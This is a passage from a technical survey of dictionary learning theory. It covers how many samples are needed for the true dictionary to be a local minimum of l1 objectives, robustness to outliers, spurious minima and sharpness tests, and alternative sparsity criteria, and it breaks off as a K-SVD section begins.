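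### Margin and fluctuation

Take two atoms with inner product $\mu = 0.6$ and Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients with $p = 0.2$. With unlimited data the true basis passes, because 0.6 is below $1-p = 0.8$. For $N$ samples, define the margin as the right side of the two-atom inequality minus the left side. Its expected value is approximately

$$N p\sqrt{2/\pi}\,(1-p-\mu) \approx 0.032N,$$

and its standard deviation is about $0.28\sqrt N$. With 100 samples the margin is 3.2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A normal approximation then gives a 13% chance that the test fails for a given atom. With 1,000 samples the average is 31.9 and the standard deviation 8.9, and the chance falls to about 1 in 6,000.

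As in the polygon examples, the margin grows like $N$ and the fluctuation only like $\sqrt N$, so the required number of samples grows with the inverse square of the gap $1-p-\mu$. Bringing the average margin to three standard deviations takes about 700 samples when the gap is 0.2 and about 2,600 when it is 0.1.

In a larger basis, the margin has to be positive for every possible tilt. Gribonval and Schnass handle this by choosing a finite set of tilts, dense enough that every other tilt is close to one of them. The size of this set grows exponentially with $K$, but the chance of failure at any one tilt shrinks exponentially with $N$. It is therefore enough for $N$ to grow in proportion to $K \log K$, where the factor of $\log K$ comes from having to make the set denser as $K$ grows.

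A sample count of order $K\log K$ is close to the minimum. Each sample supplies $K$ numbers, and a basis has $K(K-1)$ free parameters. With only $K$ samples, a learner could use the samples themselves, rescaled to length one, as atoms. Every code would then have a single nonzero entry, and no dictionary could achieve a lower l1 norm. Ruling out this trivial solution takes at least $K+1$ samples.

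Wu and Yu obtain the same order for their sharper condition. About $K\log K$ samples are enough to establish either that a true basis is a local minimum or that it is not.

### The theorem for a basis, in numbers

The order of growth hides a large constant. For $p$ below 0.8, Gribonval and Schnass bound the probability that the true basis fails to be a local minimum by

$$4K\exp\!\Big(\frac K2\log\frac{9K}{\varepsilon^2p} \;-\; \frac{Np(1-p)\,\varepsilon^2(1-2\varepsilon)}{2}\Big).$$

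Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest number below 1/5 that satisfies

$$\mu_2 \;\leq\; (1-p)(1-5\varepsilon) - \sqrt{\frac\pi2\Big(\frac KN+\varepsilon\Big)\Big(1+\frac\varepsilon p\Big)},$$

and $\mu_2$ is again the largest Euclidean length of any atom's vector of inner products with the others.

Take $K = 100$, $p = 0.1$ and $\mu_2 = 0.1$, which is far below the limit of 0.9 for unlimited data. The second formula gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.076$. The first term in the exponent is 713, and the factor $4K$ adds 6. Each sample subtracts 0.00022 from the exponent, so the bound stays above 1, and is uninformative, until $N$ reaches about 3.27 million. Another 21,000 samples bring it down to 1%.

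The requirement becomes much larger as $\mu_2$ approaches the limit:

| $\mu_2$ | Samples before the bound drops below 1 ($K = 100$, $p = 0.1$) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 million |
| 0.1 | 3.3 million |
| 0.5 | 19 million |
| 0.8 | 1.4 billion |

Close to the limit, the required number of samples grows with the inverse fourth power of the gap, whereas the two-atom calculation gave the inverse square. The difference comes from using one $\varepsilon$ to control several random quantities. One of them is the sum of products between coefficients and signs, which averages to zero. At $\mu_2 = 0.1$ the theorem allows 0.46 of the available gap of 0.8 for this sum, but with 3.3 million samples its typical size corresponds to only 0.007. Without this allowance, the theorem would still require about 700,000 samples, so the other steps of the proof are also loose.

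Simulations succeed with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. Wu and Yu needed only 2,000 samples for ten atoms to reproduce the boundary for unlimited data, whereas at $p = 0.2$ the theorem requires about 114,000, even if the atoms are orthonormal. Geng and colleagues used $5K\log K$ samples in their simulations, which would be about 2,300 for 100 atoms. Gribonval and Schnass had in mind applications with not much more than 1,000 samples per dimension, or 100,000 for a basis of 100 atoms. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the number of samples needed grows slowly with $K$, but it is not a reliable way to decide how many to collect.

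Even the slow growth depends on keeping $p$ fixed. If the number of active atoms $s$ stays fixed, $p = s/K$ shrinks as the basis grows, and each atom appears in a smaller share of the samples. Geng and colleagues derive a requirement of $K^2\log K$ for this case by treating $\varepsilon$ as a constant. But under the second formula, $\varepsilon$ must shrink roughly like $\sqrt p$ when $p$ is small, so the explicit bound eventually grows like $K^3\log K/s^2$.

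### Overcomplete dictionaries and the Lasso

For overcomplete dictionaries, the theorem of Geng and colleagues requires on the order of $K^3s$ samples. Its bound on the failure probability falls slowly, roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so reducing it from 10% to 1% takes more than a hundred times as much data. The bound for a basis falls exponentially. Geng and colleagues suggest that a more refined analysis of their certificate might bring the sample requirement closer to the one for a basis.

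Gribonval and colleagues extend their sphere argument for the Lasso objective to finite data. The argument compares the objective on a sphere of radius $r$ with its value at the centre, the true dictionary. With finite data, it requires the random fluctuation in this difference to be smaller than the expected difference.

Gribonval and colleagues bound the fluctuation of the difference between the cost at a dictionary on the sphere and the cost at the true dictionary. Both dictionaries code the same samples, so if they are close together, most of the random variation cancels. A standard bound on the fluctuation of the cost itself, valid for all dictionaries at once, is too weak. It is of order $\sqrt{dK\log N/N}$ and does not shrink with $r$, while the rise in cost on the sphere shrinks like $r^2$. Making this bound smaller than the rise would take a number of samples that grows like $1/r^4$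 (the paper's text has $1/r^2$, but its formula gives $1/r^4$).

The result is the first part of their Theorem 2. Under the conditions of the theorem for unlimited data, a local minimum lies within $r$ of the true dictionary with probability at least $1-2e^{-c}$ if

$$N > C_0\,(dK+c)\,K^2\Big(\frac{M_x^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|_2^2}\Big)^{2}\Big(\frac{r+\nu+\nu^2}{r-C_{\min}\bar\lambda}\Big)^{2}, \qquad \nu = \frac{M_\varepsilon}{M_x}+\bar\lambda .$$

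$C_0$ is a universal constant. The other symbols are those of the earlier theorem, where $M_x$ and $M_\varepsilon$ bound the lengths of the code and the noise, and $\bar\lambda$ is the penalty relative to the average coefficient. The ratio $M_x^2/\mathbb{E}\|x\|_2^2$ equals 1 if all codes have the same length and is larger otherwise.

Without noise, $r$ and $\lambda$ can shrink together. The rise on the sphere is then proportional to $r^2/K$ and the fluctuation to $r^2\sqrt{dK/N}$. The factor $r^2$ cancels, so the number of samples needed is of order $dK^3$ for any accuracy. With noise, part of the fluctuation is proportional to $r$ instead of $r^2$, so the number of samples needed gains a factor of $(M_\varepsilon/M_x)^2/r^2$. Ten times the accuracy then requires a hundred times as many samples. More samples cannot reduce the guaranteed radius below the earlier limit $C_{\min}\bar\lambda$,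 which is zero only for orthonormal dictionaries.

The theorem does not give a value for $C_0$, but the proof contains explicit numbers. Even in the easiest possible case, with 64 orthonormal atoms, no noise, and one active atom per sample with coefficient $\pm1$, the proof requires more than 100 trillion samples. As with the basis theorem, only the order of growth is informative, and even that may be too high. Gribonval and colleagues list two algorithms by Agarwal and coauthors that recover overcomplete dictionaries exactly from noiseless data with on the order of $K^2\log K$ samples, or $K\log(dK)$ if the coefficients are $\pm1$. Both algorithms need much sparser codes.

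Gribonval and colleagues prove Theorem 2 but report no simulations with it. Their 2012 draft included simulations on the Hadamard–Dirac dictionary discussed earlier.

### How few samples could be enough

All these counts are sufficient, but none of them shows that fewer samples would fail. Jung, Eldar and Görtz, in *Performance Limits of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Coding*, derived a lower bound that applies to every method, however much computation it uses. They assume $s$-sparse Gaussian coefficients and Gaussian noise, and write SNR for the variance of a nonzero coefficient divided by the variance of the noise in each coordinate. The true dictionary lies within a distance of at most $1/\sqrt K$ of a dictionary that the learner already knows. Once $N$ is large, the worst-case expected squared error of any method is still at least

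$$\frac{K^2}{5120\,N\,s\,\mathrm{SNR}} .$$

The proof reduces estimation to identifying one dictionary from a finite set. Jung and colleagues show that the small neighbourhood contains about $e^{K/32}$ well-separated dictionaries. An accurate method could identify which of them generated the data, which requires information proportional to $K$. But the dictionaries are so similar that $N$ samples provide information of at most the order of $N s\,\mathrm{SNR}/K$ times the squared error. Comparing the two amounts gives the bound.

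For a fixed error, sparsity and noise level, the number of samples must therefore grow at least like $K^2$. The bound disappears as the noise goes to zero, so it does not conflict with the $K\log K$ result for noiseless data. The theorem also requires $d \geq 192\,s\,(9+2\log(K/s))$. Since $K$ is at least $d$, the smallest dictionary it covers has about 5,000 atoms.

The table leaves out constants and uses $r$ for the distance from the true dictionary.

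| Source | Dictionary and coefficients | Noise | What the result establishes | Order of $N$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass | Incoherent basis, Bernoulli-Gaussian with fixed $p$ | None | True basis is a local minimum | $K\log K$ |
| Wu and Yu | Basis, either Gaussian model at fixed sparsity | None | Verdict for unlimited data carries over | $K\log K$ |
| Geng and colleagues | Overcomplete, $s$-sparse Gaussian, $s$ up to order $1/\mu$ | None | True dictionary and codes are a joint local minimum | $K^3s$ |
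| Gribonval and colleagues | Overcomplete, $s$-sparse with bounded coefficients, low cumulative coherence | None | Lasso minimum within $r$, with $r$ proportional to $\lambda$ | $dK^3$ |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Same | Bounded | Lasso minimum within $r$ | $dK^3(M_\varepsilon/M_x)^2/r^2$ |
| Jung and colleagues | Basis or overcomplete, $s$-sparse Gaussian | Gaussian | No method reaches an expected squared error of $r^2$ with fewer | $K^2/(s\,\mathrm{SNR}\,r^2)$ |

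The last two rows both contain the factor $1/r^2$, but their other factors differ greatly. Jung and colleagues compare $K^2$ with $dK^3$, which differ by a factor of $dK$, or about 16,000 for 256 atoms in 64 dimensions. The gap is wider if both rows use the same measure of noise. Noise with a fixed variance in each coordinate has a length that grows like $\sqrt d$, so $(M_\varepsilon/M_x)^2$ is roughly $d/(s\,\mathrm{SNR})$. The upper count is then $d^2K$ times the lower one, or about a million times for the same dictionary.

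As of 2015, it was unclear which bound on the number of samples was looser. Gribonval and colleagues thought that either could be improved. For example, proving that the fluctuations shrink like $1/N$ instead of $1/\sqrt N$ would reduce their sample count from $dK^3$ to $dK^2$.

Jung and colleagues also tested the ITKM algorithm, which alternates between assigning samples to atoms and averaging them. They ran it from a favourable starting point in 8 dimensions, with 8 or 16 atoms, two of them active per sample. The squared error fell roughly as $1/N$, as in the lower bound, but remained far above it. They could not tell whether the algorithm was inefficient or the bound was too low. These dictionaries are much too small to meet the theorem's conditions, so the experiment supports the dependence on $N$ but not on $K$.

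### Dense samples and arbitrary outliers

The word "outlier" has two meanings in this literature. Gribonval and Schnass use it for the dense Bernoulli-Gaussian samples described earlier. With $K = 100$ and $p = 0.1$, about 4% of samples have 16 or more nonzero coefficients. These samples are still combinations of the true atoms with random signs, and the theorem's limit $1-p$ and sample count already account for them.

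Gribonval and colleagues use "outlier" for samples that may have no relation to the true dictionary, such as corrupted recordings or data from another source. Every ordinary sample, or inlier, in their model has exactly $s$ active atoms, so a dense Bernoulli-Gaussian sample would also count as an outlier in their theorem.

For a basis with exact reconstruction, an arbitrary outlier enters the first-order test like any other sample, through its code in the true basis, which is usually dense. In the two-atom example with 1,000 samples, the average margin was 31.9, and an outlier with coefficients $(1,-1)$ lowers it by $1+\mu = 1.6$. The true basis would therefore typically remain a local minimum with 19 such outliers, or about 2% of the data. The size of the outliers also matters, since a single one with coefficients $(1,-20)$ would be enough to make the true basis fail the test.

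### Two bounds on outliers for the Lasso

The second part of Theorem 2 adds outliers to the $N$ inliers. On the sphere of radius $r$, the inliers raise the total objective by at least a known amount. If the outliers cannot lower it by as much, a local minimum remains inside the sphere.

The cruder of the two bounds uses only the fact that a code of all zeros is always available. An outlier $y$ therefore costs between 0 and $\tfrac12\|y\|_2^2$ under any dictionary, and changing the dictionary cannot save more than that. With unlimited inliers, this leads to the condition

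$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{outliers}}\|y\|_2^2 \;\leq\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x\|_2^2}{4K}\Big(1-\frac{C_{\min}\bar\lambda}{r}\Big)r^2 ,$$

with a further reduction when the number of inliers is finite. The tolerated energy shrinks with the square of the target radius, because the inliers' contribution does too. For 100 orthonormal atoms with one active per sample, and outliers as long as the inliers, a radius of 0.05 allows one outlier per 160,000 inliers. A radius of 0.005 allows one per 16 million.

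This is too pessimistic, because a tiny change to the dictionary cannot remove an outlier's entire cost. Moving the dictionary by $r$ changes that cost by at most about $r$ times the length of the code times the length of the reconstruction error. At the Lasso solution, every atom's inner product with the error is at most $\lambda$ in absolute value. If the atoms span the whole space, the error's length is therefore at most proportional to $\lambda$. Moving the dictionary by $r$ can then lower the outlier's cost by at most a multiple of $\lambda r\|y\|_2$.

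When $\lambda$ is proportional to $r$, this effect shrinks like $r^2$, at the same rate as the inliers' contribution, and the target radius drops out. With unlimited inliers, the finer condition has the form

$$\frac1N\sum_{\text{outliers}}\|y\|_2 \;\leq\; C\,\frac{\sqrt s\;\mathbb{E}\|x\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}|x|}\cdot\frac{A^{3/2}}{K^{5/2}}\Big(1-\frac{C_{\min}\bar\lambda}{r}\Big)\frac{r}{\bar\lambda} .$$

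$A$ measures how well the atoms cover the space, and is the largest value such that $\|D_0^\top v\|_2^2 \geq A\|v\|_2^2$ for every vector $v$. The finer bound requires $A$ to be positive, so the atoms must span all $d$ dimensions. Gribonval and colleagues call such a dictionary "complete", even if it has more atoms than dimensions, and consider the assumption mild. Without it, an outlier at right angles to every atom would leave an error that does not shrink with $\lambda$.

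The finer bound also adds up the outliers' lengths instead of their squared lengths, so an outlier 100 times as long as the others counts 100 times as much, instead of the 10,000 times it counts in the crude bound.

The crude bound can allow more outliers than the finer one. The theorem states the finer bound with $C = 1/6$, but multiplying out the steps of the proof gives $C = 1/288$. With $C = 1/288$, the finer bound tolerates about one outlier per 100 million inliers in the example with 100 orthonormal atoms, and the crude bound allows more when the target radius is above about 0.002. With $C = 1/6$, this threshold is about 0.014. The advantage of the finer bound is that it stays the same as the radius goes to zero, so a fixed share of outliers does not limit the accuracy.

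That advantage requires $\lambda$ to shrink along with $r$, which is possible only without noise. For an orthonormal dictionary with noise, $r$ can still go to zero but $\lambda$ cannot, so the tolerated total length shrinks in proportion to $r$.

Gribonval and colleagues describe this robustness as a side effect of the conditions on the inliers, since nothing in the Lasso objective is designed to resist outliers. The numerical limits are probably as pessimistic as the sample counts, because they assume every outlier pushes the dictionary in the same harmful direction. Unrelated outliers would usually push in different directions and partly cancel out.

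## Other minima, and how to check a dictionary you have learned

With enough samples, the first-order test reliably shows whether the true dictionary is a local minimum. Training usually starts from a random dictionary, however, and can stop at a different local minimum even when the true one passes. Wang and colleagues give a radius around a true basis within which no dictionary has a lower expected cost. For the two Gaussian models it is

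$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,q}{8\sqrt2\,\|D_0\|^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the largest ratio $\rho_k$ with unlimited data and $q$ is the probability from Wu and Yu's theorem that one atom is off when another is on. For ten orthonormal atoms with two active per sample, the radius is 0.079, which allows each atom to move by about 1.4 degrees if all ten move equally. For 101 atoms with five active and all inner products equal to 0.2, it is only 0.002. A random start is almost always much further away. Even a start inside the radius comes with no promise, because other local minima with a higher cost could exist there too.

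### The cost surface in two dimensions

Gribonval and Schnass plotted the two-dimensional cost surface for a true pair of atoms with inner product 0.05, and it had no spurious minima. Because the cost grows without limit as the two candidate atoms merge, they plotted $-1/\text{cost}$, which has the same minima.

In their hundred draws per setting, spurious minima were also rare at small $p$, even for atoms with a large inner product. Wu and Yu's theorem explains the boundary $\mu < 1-p$ for the true minimum, but not why there were so few spurious ones.

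Rotating a candidate pair of orthonormal atoms away from the true pair, with Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients, shows part of the reason. Samples that use both atoms have the same Gaussian distribution in every direction, so the average $\ell_1$ norm of their coefficients stays the same. For samples that use one atom, the norm grows by up to 41% at 45 degrees. With $p = 0.7$, the total rises steadily to 12% above its minimum, and there is no second minimum among the orthonormal pairs. Gribonval and Schnass hoped for a theorem that would rule out other minima in any number of dimensions under the same random model, since any decent descent method would then find the true basis.

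### A local minimum that is not global

This changes if the sizes of the two coefficients depend on each other. Wang and colleagues give an example with two orthonormal atoms, each active independently with probability 0.67. The values of their coefficients are drawn from an equal mixture of two Gaussian distributions. In both, each coefficient has variance 101, but the covariance is 99 in one and −99 in the other. When both atoms are active, their coefficients have nearly the same size, so the sample lies close to one of the two diagonals.

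The table compares the expected cost of the true pair with that of the diagonals, calculated from this model.

| Samples | Share of the data | Average cost, true atoms | Average cost, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active atom | 44% | 8.02 | 11.34 |
| Two active atoms | 45% | 16.04 | 12.41 |
| All samples, including empty ones | 100% | 10.75 | 10.59 |

The diagonals have the lower cost, and Wang and colleagues also found the global minimum away from the true pair in a simulation with 2,000 samples. The true pair still passes the first-order test by the widest possible margin, with a ratio of 0, because its atoms are orthogonal and the signs cancel on average. Among orthonormal pairs, the cost rises to 11.33 at a rotation of about 19 degrees and then falls towards the diagonals, so a descent method that starts beyond 19 degrees ends at the wrong pair.

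People usually run a dictionary learning program several times and keep the result with the lowest objective value. Here that procedure would discard the true dictionary even if one of the runs found it.

### Only the true dictionary can be sharp

In this example, the cost has a corner at the true pair and a smooth bottom at the diagonals. Wang and colleagues generalize this difference. Around a sharp minimum, the cost rises at least linearly with distance, and they call the guaranteed slope its sharpness. By the earlier first-order test, a true basis is sharp exactly when its largest ratio $\rho$ is below 1. For ten orthonormal atoms with two active, their lower bound on the sharpness is 0.10.

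Their main theorem is that only the true basis, up to reordering and sign flips, can be a sharp local minimum of the expected cost, so if the true basis is not a sharp local minimum, no basis is.

Suppose another basis has a coefficient that mixes two true ones, such as $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2$. If the coefficients vary continuously, the two parts almost never cancel, so the mixture is zero only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both zero. Those samples use at most $K-2$ true atoms, so they span at most $K-2$ dimensions. By the first-order test, however, the samples in which an atom's coefficient is zero must span $K-1$ dimensions at a sharp minimum. Every coefficient of a basis at a sharp minimum must therefore be a multiple of a single true coefficient, which makes the basis the true one.

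The argument fails when coefficients take only a few values, because exact cancellations then happen often. Wang and colleagues exclude such models, and two small cases show why they have to:

- If two orthonormal atoms have coefficients of $\pm1$, both the true pair and the diagonals are sharp minima. The diagonals have the lower cost once $p$ exceeds 0.586.
- In the parent-and-child data with all coefficients equal to 1, the true basis fails, but the basis made of the parent and the merged atom gives every sample a single nonzero coefficient and is a sharp minimum. If the sizes vary independently and continuously, there is no sharp minimum at all.

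Finite data also create accidental corners. In two dimensions, a candidate atom that points exactly at one data point gives that sample a zero coefficient, however wrong the atom is. A corner made by one sample in $N$ is weak, with a sharpness of order $1/N$. Wang and colleagues prove that, for samples of bounded length, the chance of a spurious minimum with sharpness above any fixed level goes to zero as $N/K$ grows. Their bound is loose. For ten atoms, samples of length at most 5 and candidate dictionaries with eigenvalues between 0.5 and 2, the bound is uninformative about spurious minima of sharpness 0.05 until there are about 4 billion samples.

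The theorem does not determine how many non-sharp minima exist or how often an optimiser stops at one. It also covers only noiseless data and complete dictionaries, so it does not apply to the spurious minima that sparse autoencoders may reach in training. Wang and colleagues think an extension to overcomplete dictionaries is possible, but the objective then involves a second minimisation, over the bases formed from the atoms.

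### Testing a learned dictionary

Only the true basis can be a sharp local minimum, so we can check a learned basis without knowing the true one by testing whether it is sharp. Wang and colleagues do this by splitting the test into $K$ small problems.

For atom $k$, keep $a_k$ fixed and replace every other atom $a_h$ with $a_h - w_h a_k$, rescaled to length one. If $\beta_{hn}$ is the learned coefficient of atom $h$ in sample $n$, and $M_{kh}$ is the inner product of the learned atoms $k$ and $h$, the new total cost is exactly

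$$F_k(w) = \sum_n\Big|\beta_{kn} + \sum_{h\neq k} w_h\beta_{hn}\Big| \;+\; \sum_{h\neq k}\sqrt{(w_h-M_{kh})^2+1-M_{kh}^2}\;\sum_n|\beta_{hn}| .$$

The square root is the length of $a_h - w_h a_k$ before rescaling. This function is convex even though the full problem is not. The point $w = 0$ corresponds to the learned dictionary, and Wang and colleagues prove that the dictionary is a sharp local minimum exactly when $w = 0$ is a sharp minimum of each of the $K$ functions.

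To detect a corner, they change the function slightly, which moves a smooth minimum but leaves one at a corner in place. The test follows these steps:

1. Compute the codes $D^{-1}y$ of all samples with the learned dictionary $D$.
2. Add a little random Gaussian noise to the atoms and compute their new inner products.
3. Put these inner products into each $F_k$ in place of $M_{kh}$, keep the original codes, and minimise.
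4. Record the largest squared distance between a minimiser and zero. If it is below a threshold, such as $10^{-6}$, declare the dictionary sharp.

In the six-sample example used earlier to derive the test, the atoms have inner product 0.6 and the true pair is a sharp minimum. Both minimisers stay at zero as long as the inner product altered by the noise is below 0.667, so noise that raises it by 0.07 makes this sharp minimum fail the test.

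For a basis with exact zeros, the linear programmes described earlier give the ratio itself, with no noise level to choose. The perturbation test is more convenient for the output of an optimiser, which usually stops a tiny distance from the minimum and leaves numbers like $10^{-7}$ where there should be zeros. The minimisers then move by about that distance, far too little to cross the threshold. The test's running time grows in proportion to $NK^2$, and with 50 atoms and 400 samples it took a few seconds at most on a laptop.

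### What a pass or a fail means

If the data are noiseless, the coefficients vary continuously and there are plenty of samples, a pass is strong evidence that the learned basis is the true one. It is stronger evidence than a low cost, which the diagonals also had. A pass can still mislead:

- With discrete coefficients, a wrong basis can be sharp, as the merged parent-and-child basis was.
- With few samples and very weak noise, an accidental corner can pass.
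- The theory requires the minimisers to stay put under every small change of the inner products, but the program tries only one random change. A rounded minimum may happen to move by less than the threshold.

A failed check can have several causes. The optimiser may have stopped at a spurious minimum, and another start may help. If every run fails, the true basis itself may not be sharp, because the codes are too dense, the atoms overlap too much or the features occur together too often. In that case, more restarts won't help. Measurement noise also removes the corner. Wang and colleagues suggest checking the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, when noise is substantial, but they did not develop this idea.

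The noise level of the test also matters. Wang and colleagues tried levels from 0.05 to 0.5 on true bases of 20 atoms with equal inner products, using 1,600 samples with ten active atoms. The theoretical limit on the inner product in this setting is 0.166.

| Inner products of the two bases compared | Noise levels at which the test separated them |
|---|---|
| 0.103 (sharp) and 0.198 (not sharp) | 0.05 to 0.3 |
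| 0.135 (sharp) and 0.182 (not sharp) | 0.05 to 0.1 |

In the easier comparison, the recorded distance was about $10^{-12}$ for the sharp basis and about 1 for the other. The usable range shrinks near the limit, where a user most needs a reliable answer. Wang and colleagues know of no good rule for choosing the level, because the best level depends on how the data arose.

They also used the test to estimate how many samples it takes for a true basis to pass. With an inner product of 0.5 and five active atoms, they report a 50% pass rate at 253 samples for 12 atoms and 375 for 20, and roughly $16.5K + 63$ samples for larger bases. These results contradict their own theorem, which limits the inner product to 0.35 for 20 atoms and 0.42 for 70 when five atoms are active. A basis with an inner product of 0.5 should therefore fail once there are enough samples. Either the paper misstates a setting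 or the test passed bases that are not sharp, so the sample counts are not a safe guide.

### Block coordinate descent

Wang and colleagues also use the functions $F_k$ to train a dictionary. Their method, dictionary learning by block coordinate descent (DL-BCD), minimises each $F_k$ in turn, without added noise. Unlike alternating minimisation, it updates the dictionary and the codes together, so it works under exact reconstruction. Each step solves a convex problem and never raises the objective.

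They add an option to ignore coefficients larger than a threshold $\tau$ when setting up each step. The method then lowers the sum of $\min(|\beta_{kn}|, \tau)$ instead of the l1 norm. The l1 norm penalizes large coefficients heavily, which can stop the true dictionary from being a local minimum, and the cap removes that effect.

The simulations used 2 to 20 random Gaussian atoms, with $100K$ samples and noise about a hundredth the size of the signal. Wang and colleagues ran 100 trials for each number of atoms and each sparsity level, and counted a trial as a success if the relative squared error was below 0.01. DL-BCD with $\tau = 0.5$ recovered the dictionary more often than four established programs, including SPAMS and the linear-programming method of Spielman and colleagues. EM-BiG-AMP, a message-passing method, came second. DL-BCD took about as long as K-SVD, and SPAMS was the fastest.

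The winning version minimises the capped cost, so its success is not evidence for plain l1. Wang and colleagues also chose $\tau = 0.5$ after trying six values, which may slightly overstate that version's advantage.

### Finding one atom at a time

Monotone descent is still not guaranteed to reach the true basis. Apart from those that use volume-based criteria, the methods with global guarantees for a basis look for one row of the coefficient matrix at a time instead of solving the full problem. When $D_0$ is a basis, every row of $X$ is a combination $v^\top Y$ of the rows of the data. A vector $v$ that makes $v^\top Y$ as sparse as possible should therefore give the coefficients of a single atom. Minimising $\|v^\top Y\|_1$ alone would give $v = 0$, so each method needs a constraint to exclude that solution.

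Spielman and colleagues require $r^\top v = 1$, where $r$ is one sample or the sum of two. This makes the problem a linear programme, and its solution tends to pick out the atom with the largest coefficient in $r$. Summing two samples helps because an atom active in both can have a clearly larger coefficient than the rest. After solving many such programmes, the algorithm keeps the sparsest rows that are linearly independent.

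The method stops working at around $\sqrt K$ active atoms, up to logarithmic factors. Beyond that point, a $v$ that blends all the atoms in $r$ has a lower $\ell_1$ objective than one that isolates a single atom, because several of these atoms are often active together and their contributions partly cancel. Spielman and colleagues prove that algorithms of this style then fail with high probability.

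Sun, Qu and Wright (2015), in *Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere*, require $\|v\|_2 = 1$ instead. The problem is no longer convex, but recovery still works when a fixed fraction of the atoms are active. They replace the absolute value $|z|$ with the smooth function $\eta\log\cosh(z/\eta)$, which approximates it closely when $\eta$ is small. For an orthonormal dictionary and enough samples, the only local minima lie within a distance of order $\eta$ of the true atoms and their negatives. Everywhere else the surface has either a clear slope or a direction in which it curves downwards. Their trust-region method, which uses second derivatives to leave saddle points, therefore reaches one of these minima from any starting point.

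For other bases, a step called preconditioning first multiplies the data by $(YY^\top)^{-1/2}$, up to a constant. If the coefficients are uncorrelated with equal variance, $YY^\top$ is nearly proportional to $D_0D_0^\top$, and the transformed data look as if they came from an orthonormal dictionary. Bases that fail the first-order test because their atoms overlap can then pass it. For example, with 101 atoms, five active on average and all inner products equal to 0.5, the true basis is not a local minimum of the usual cost. After preconditioning it becomes nearly orthonormal, and orthonormal bases pass at any $p$ below 1. Preconditioning does not solve the problem of features that occur together, because it assumes uncorrelated coefficients.

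In *Subgradient Descent Learns Orthogonal Dictionaries*, Bai, Jiang and Sun (2018) keep the plain l1 norm and the constraint $\|v\|_2 = 1$, but prove their result only for orthonormal dictionaries. With unlimited data, the cost is stationary only at the true atoms and at equal-weight mixtures of two or more atoms, with any signs. The mixtures are all saddle points. With three atoms, there are 6 minima (each atom and its negative) and 20 saddle points.

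Their algorithm repeatedly steps downhill along a subgradient, which replaces the gradient at corners, and rescales $v$ to length one. A random start has at least a 50% chance of landing in a region from which the algorithm reaches an atom, and each atom is equally likely. Running the algorithm from on the order of $K\log K$ random starts therefore finds all the atoms.

| Method | Problem for one row | Dictionary | Active atoms | Samples in the theorem |
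|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | l1 norm with a linear constraint | Any basis | Up to about $\sqrt K$ | $K^2\log^2K$ |
| Sun and colleagues | Smoothed l1 norm on the sphere, after preconditioning | Any basis | $p$ below 1/3 | Polynomial in $K$, more for ill-conditioned bases |
| Bai and colleagues | Plain l1 norm on the sphere | Orthonormal | $p$ up to 1/2 | $K^4\log^3K/p^2$ |

All three guarantees assume noiseless data and independent random coefficients. In simulations with 30 to 100 atoms, Bai and colleagues needed only about $K^2$ samples, but 100 atoms took about 2,300 runs. With finite data, they also found suspicious local minima near the saddle points. These may be accidental corners, but because of them Bai and colleagues call their description of the surface "almost global".

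Spurious minima may be less of a problem on real data than in the worst case. Sun and colleagues cut each photograph into 4,096 patches of 8 by 8 pixels and fitted an orthonormal dictionary to it from 100 random starts, using a Lasso objective and alternating minimisation. For each photograph, the final l1 values from the 100 starts differed by less than one part in a thousand. This suggests that spurious minima were not a problem, but photographs have no known true dictionary to compare the results with.

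A successful fit does not show that the data are sparse either. Bai and colleagues learned bases for two photographs and measured sparsity by dividing the l1 norm of each code by its Euclidean length. This ratio is 1 for a single active atom and 8 for 64 equally active ones. It averages 6.4 for a code of 64 independent Gaussian numbers, none of which is zero. Bai and colleagues considered both of their bases reasonable, although the ratios averaged 5.9 and 6.4.

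## Other criteria to use when l1 fails

When the true dictionary fails the first-order test, a different objective can sometimes recover it, depending on why l1 failed. The main alternatives change the penalty on each coefficient or add a term that depends on the dictionary.

### Counting nonzeros and powers below one

The most direct measure of sparsity is the number of nonzero coefficients. A family of objectives connects this count to the l1 norm by raising each absolute coefficient to a power:

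$$\min_{D,X:\ DX=Y}\ \sum_{k,n}|x_{kn}|^{\theta}, \qquad 0<\theta<1 .$$

We write the exponent as $\theta$ because $p$, the symbol most papers use, already stands for the activity probability here. At $\theta = 1$ the sum is the l1 norm, and as $\theta$ approaches 0 it approaches the number of nonzero entries.

In the first-order test with $\theta$ below 1, a tilt of size $t$ still changes the penalty on each nonzero coefficient in proportion to $t$. But the penalty on a zero coefficient that becomes nonzero rises in proportion to $|t|^\theta$, which is far larger when $t$ is small. With $\theta = 1/2$, a tilt of 0.0001 adds a penalty of order 0.01 for the zero coefficients and lowers the penalty on the nonzero ones by only about 0.0001. A true basis is therefore a strict local minimum whenever every tilt makes some zero coefficient nonzero. This condition holds if, for each atom, the samples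 that don't use it span the other $K-1$ dimensions.

The overlap between the atoms no longer matters. The basis of 101 atoms fails the l1 test when the inner product exceeds 0.415, but with enough samples it is now a local minimum at any inner product below 1.

Unfortunately, the same argument shows that wrong dictionaries can also be local minima. In two dimensions, an atom that points exactly at a data point creates a single zero coefficient. Under l1 this produces only a weak corner in the objective, but for $\theta$ below 1 it is enough to hold the atom in place. Any two samples in different directions therefore define a local minimum. In the two-dimensional experiment where Gribonval and Schnass found no spurious l1 minima, about 490 samples use both atoms. Together with the two true directions, they would create about 120,000 local minima.

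The basin around the true dictionary can also be tiny. Suppose a child feature occurs with its parent in 95% of its samples and alone in the rest, with all coefficients equal to 1. The true dictionary is a local minimum for $\theta = 1/2$, although it fails the l1 test. But tilting the child's atom towards the parent raises the objective only for the first 0.16 degrees, and beyond 0.63 degrees the objective is lower than at the true dictionary.

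The plain count of nonzeros is even harder to optimise. A small tilt of any basis leaves its nonzero coefficients nonzero, so every basis is a local minimum in the weak sense. Hu and Huang (2023), in *Global Identifiability of ℓ1-based Dictionary Learning via Matrix Volume Optimization*, point out another drawback. Uniqueness theorems that limit every sample to $s$ nonzeros don't allow even one dense sample, whereas the l1 theorems do.

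### The K-SVD criterion

K-SVD is a popular dictionary learning algorithm that fixes the number of active atoms and minimises the reconstruction error:

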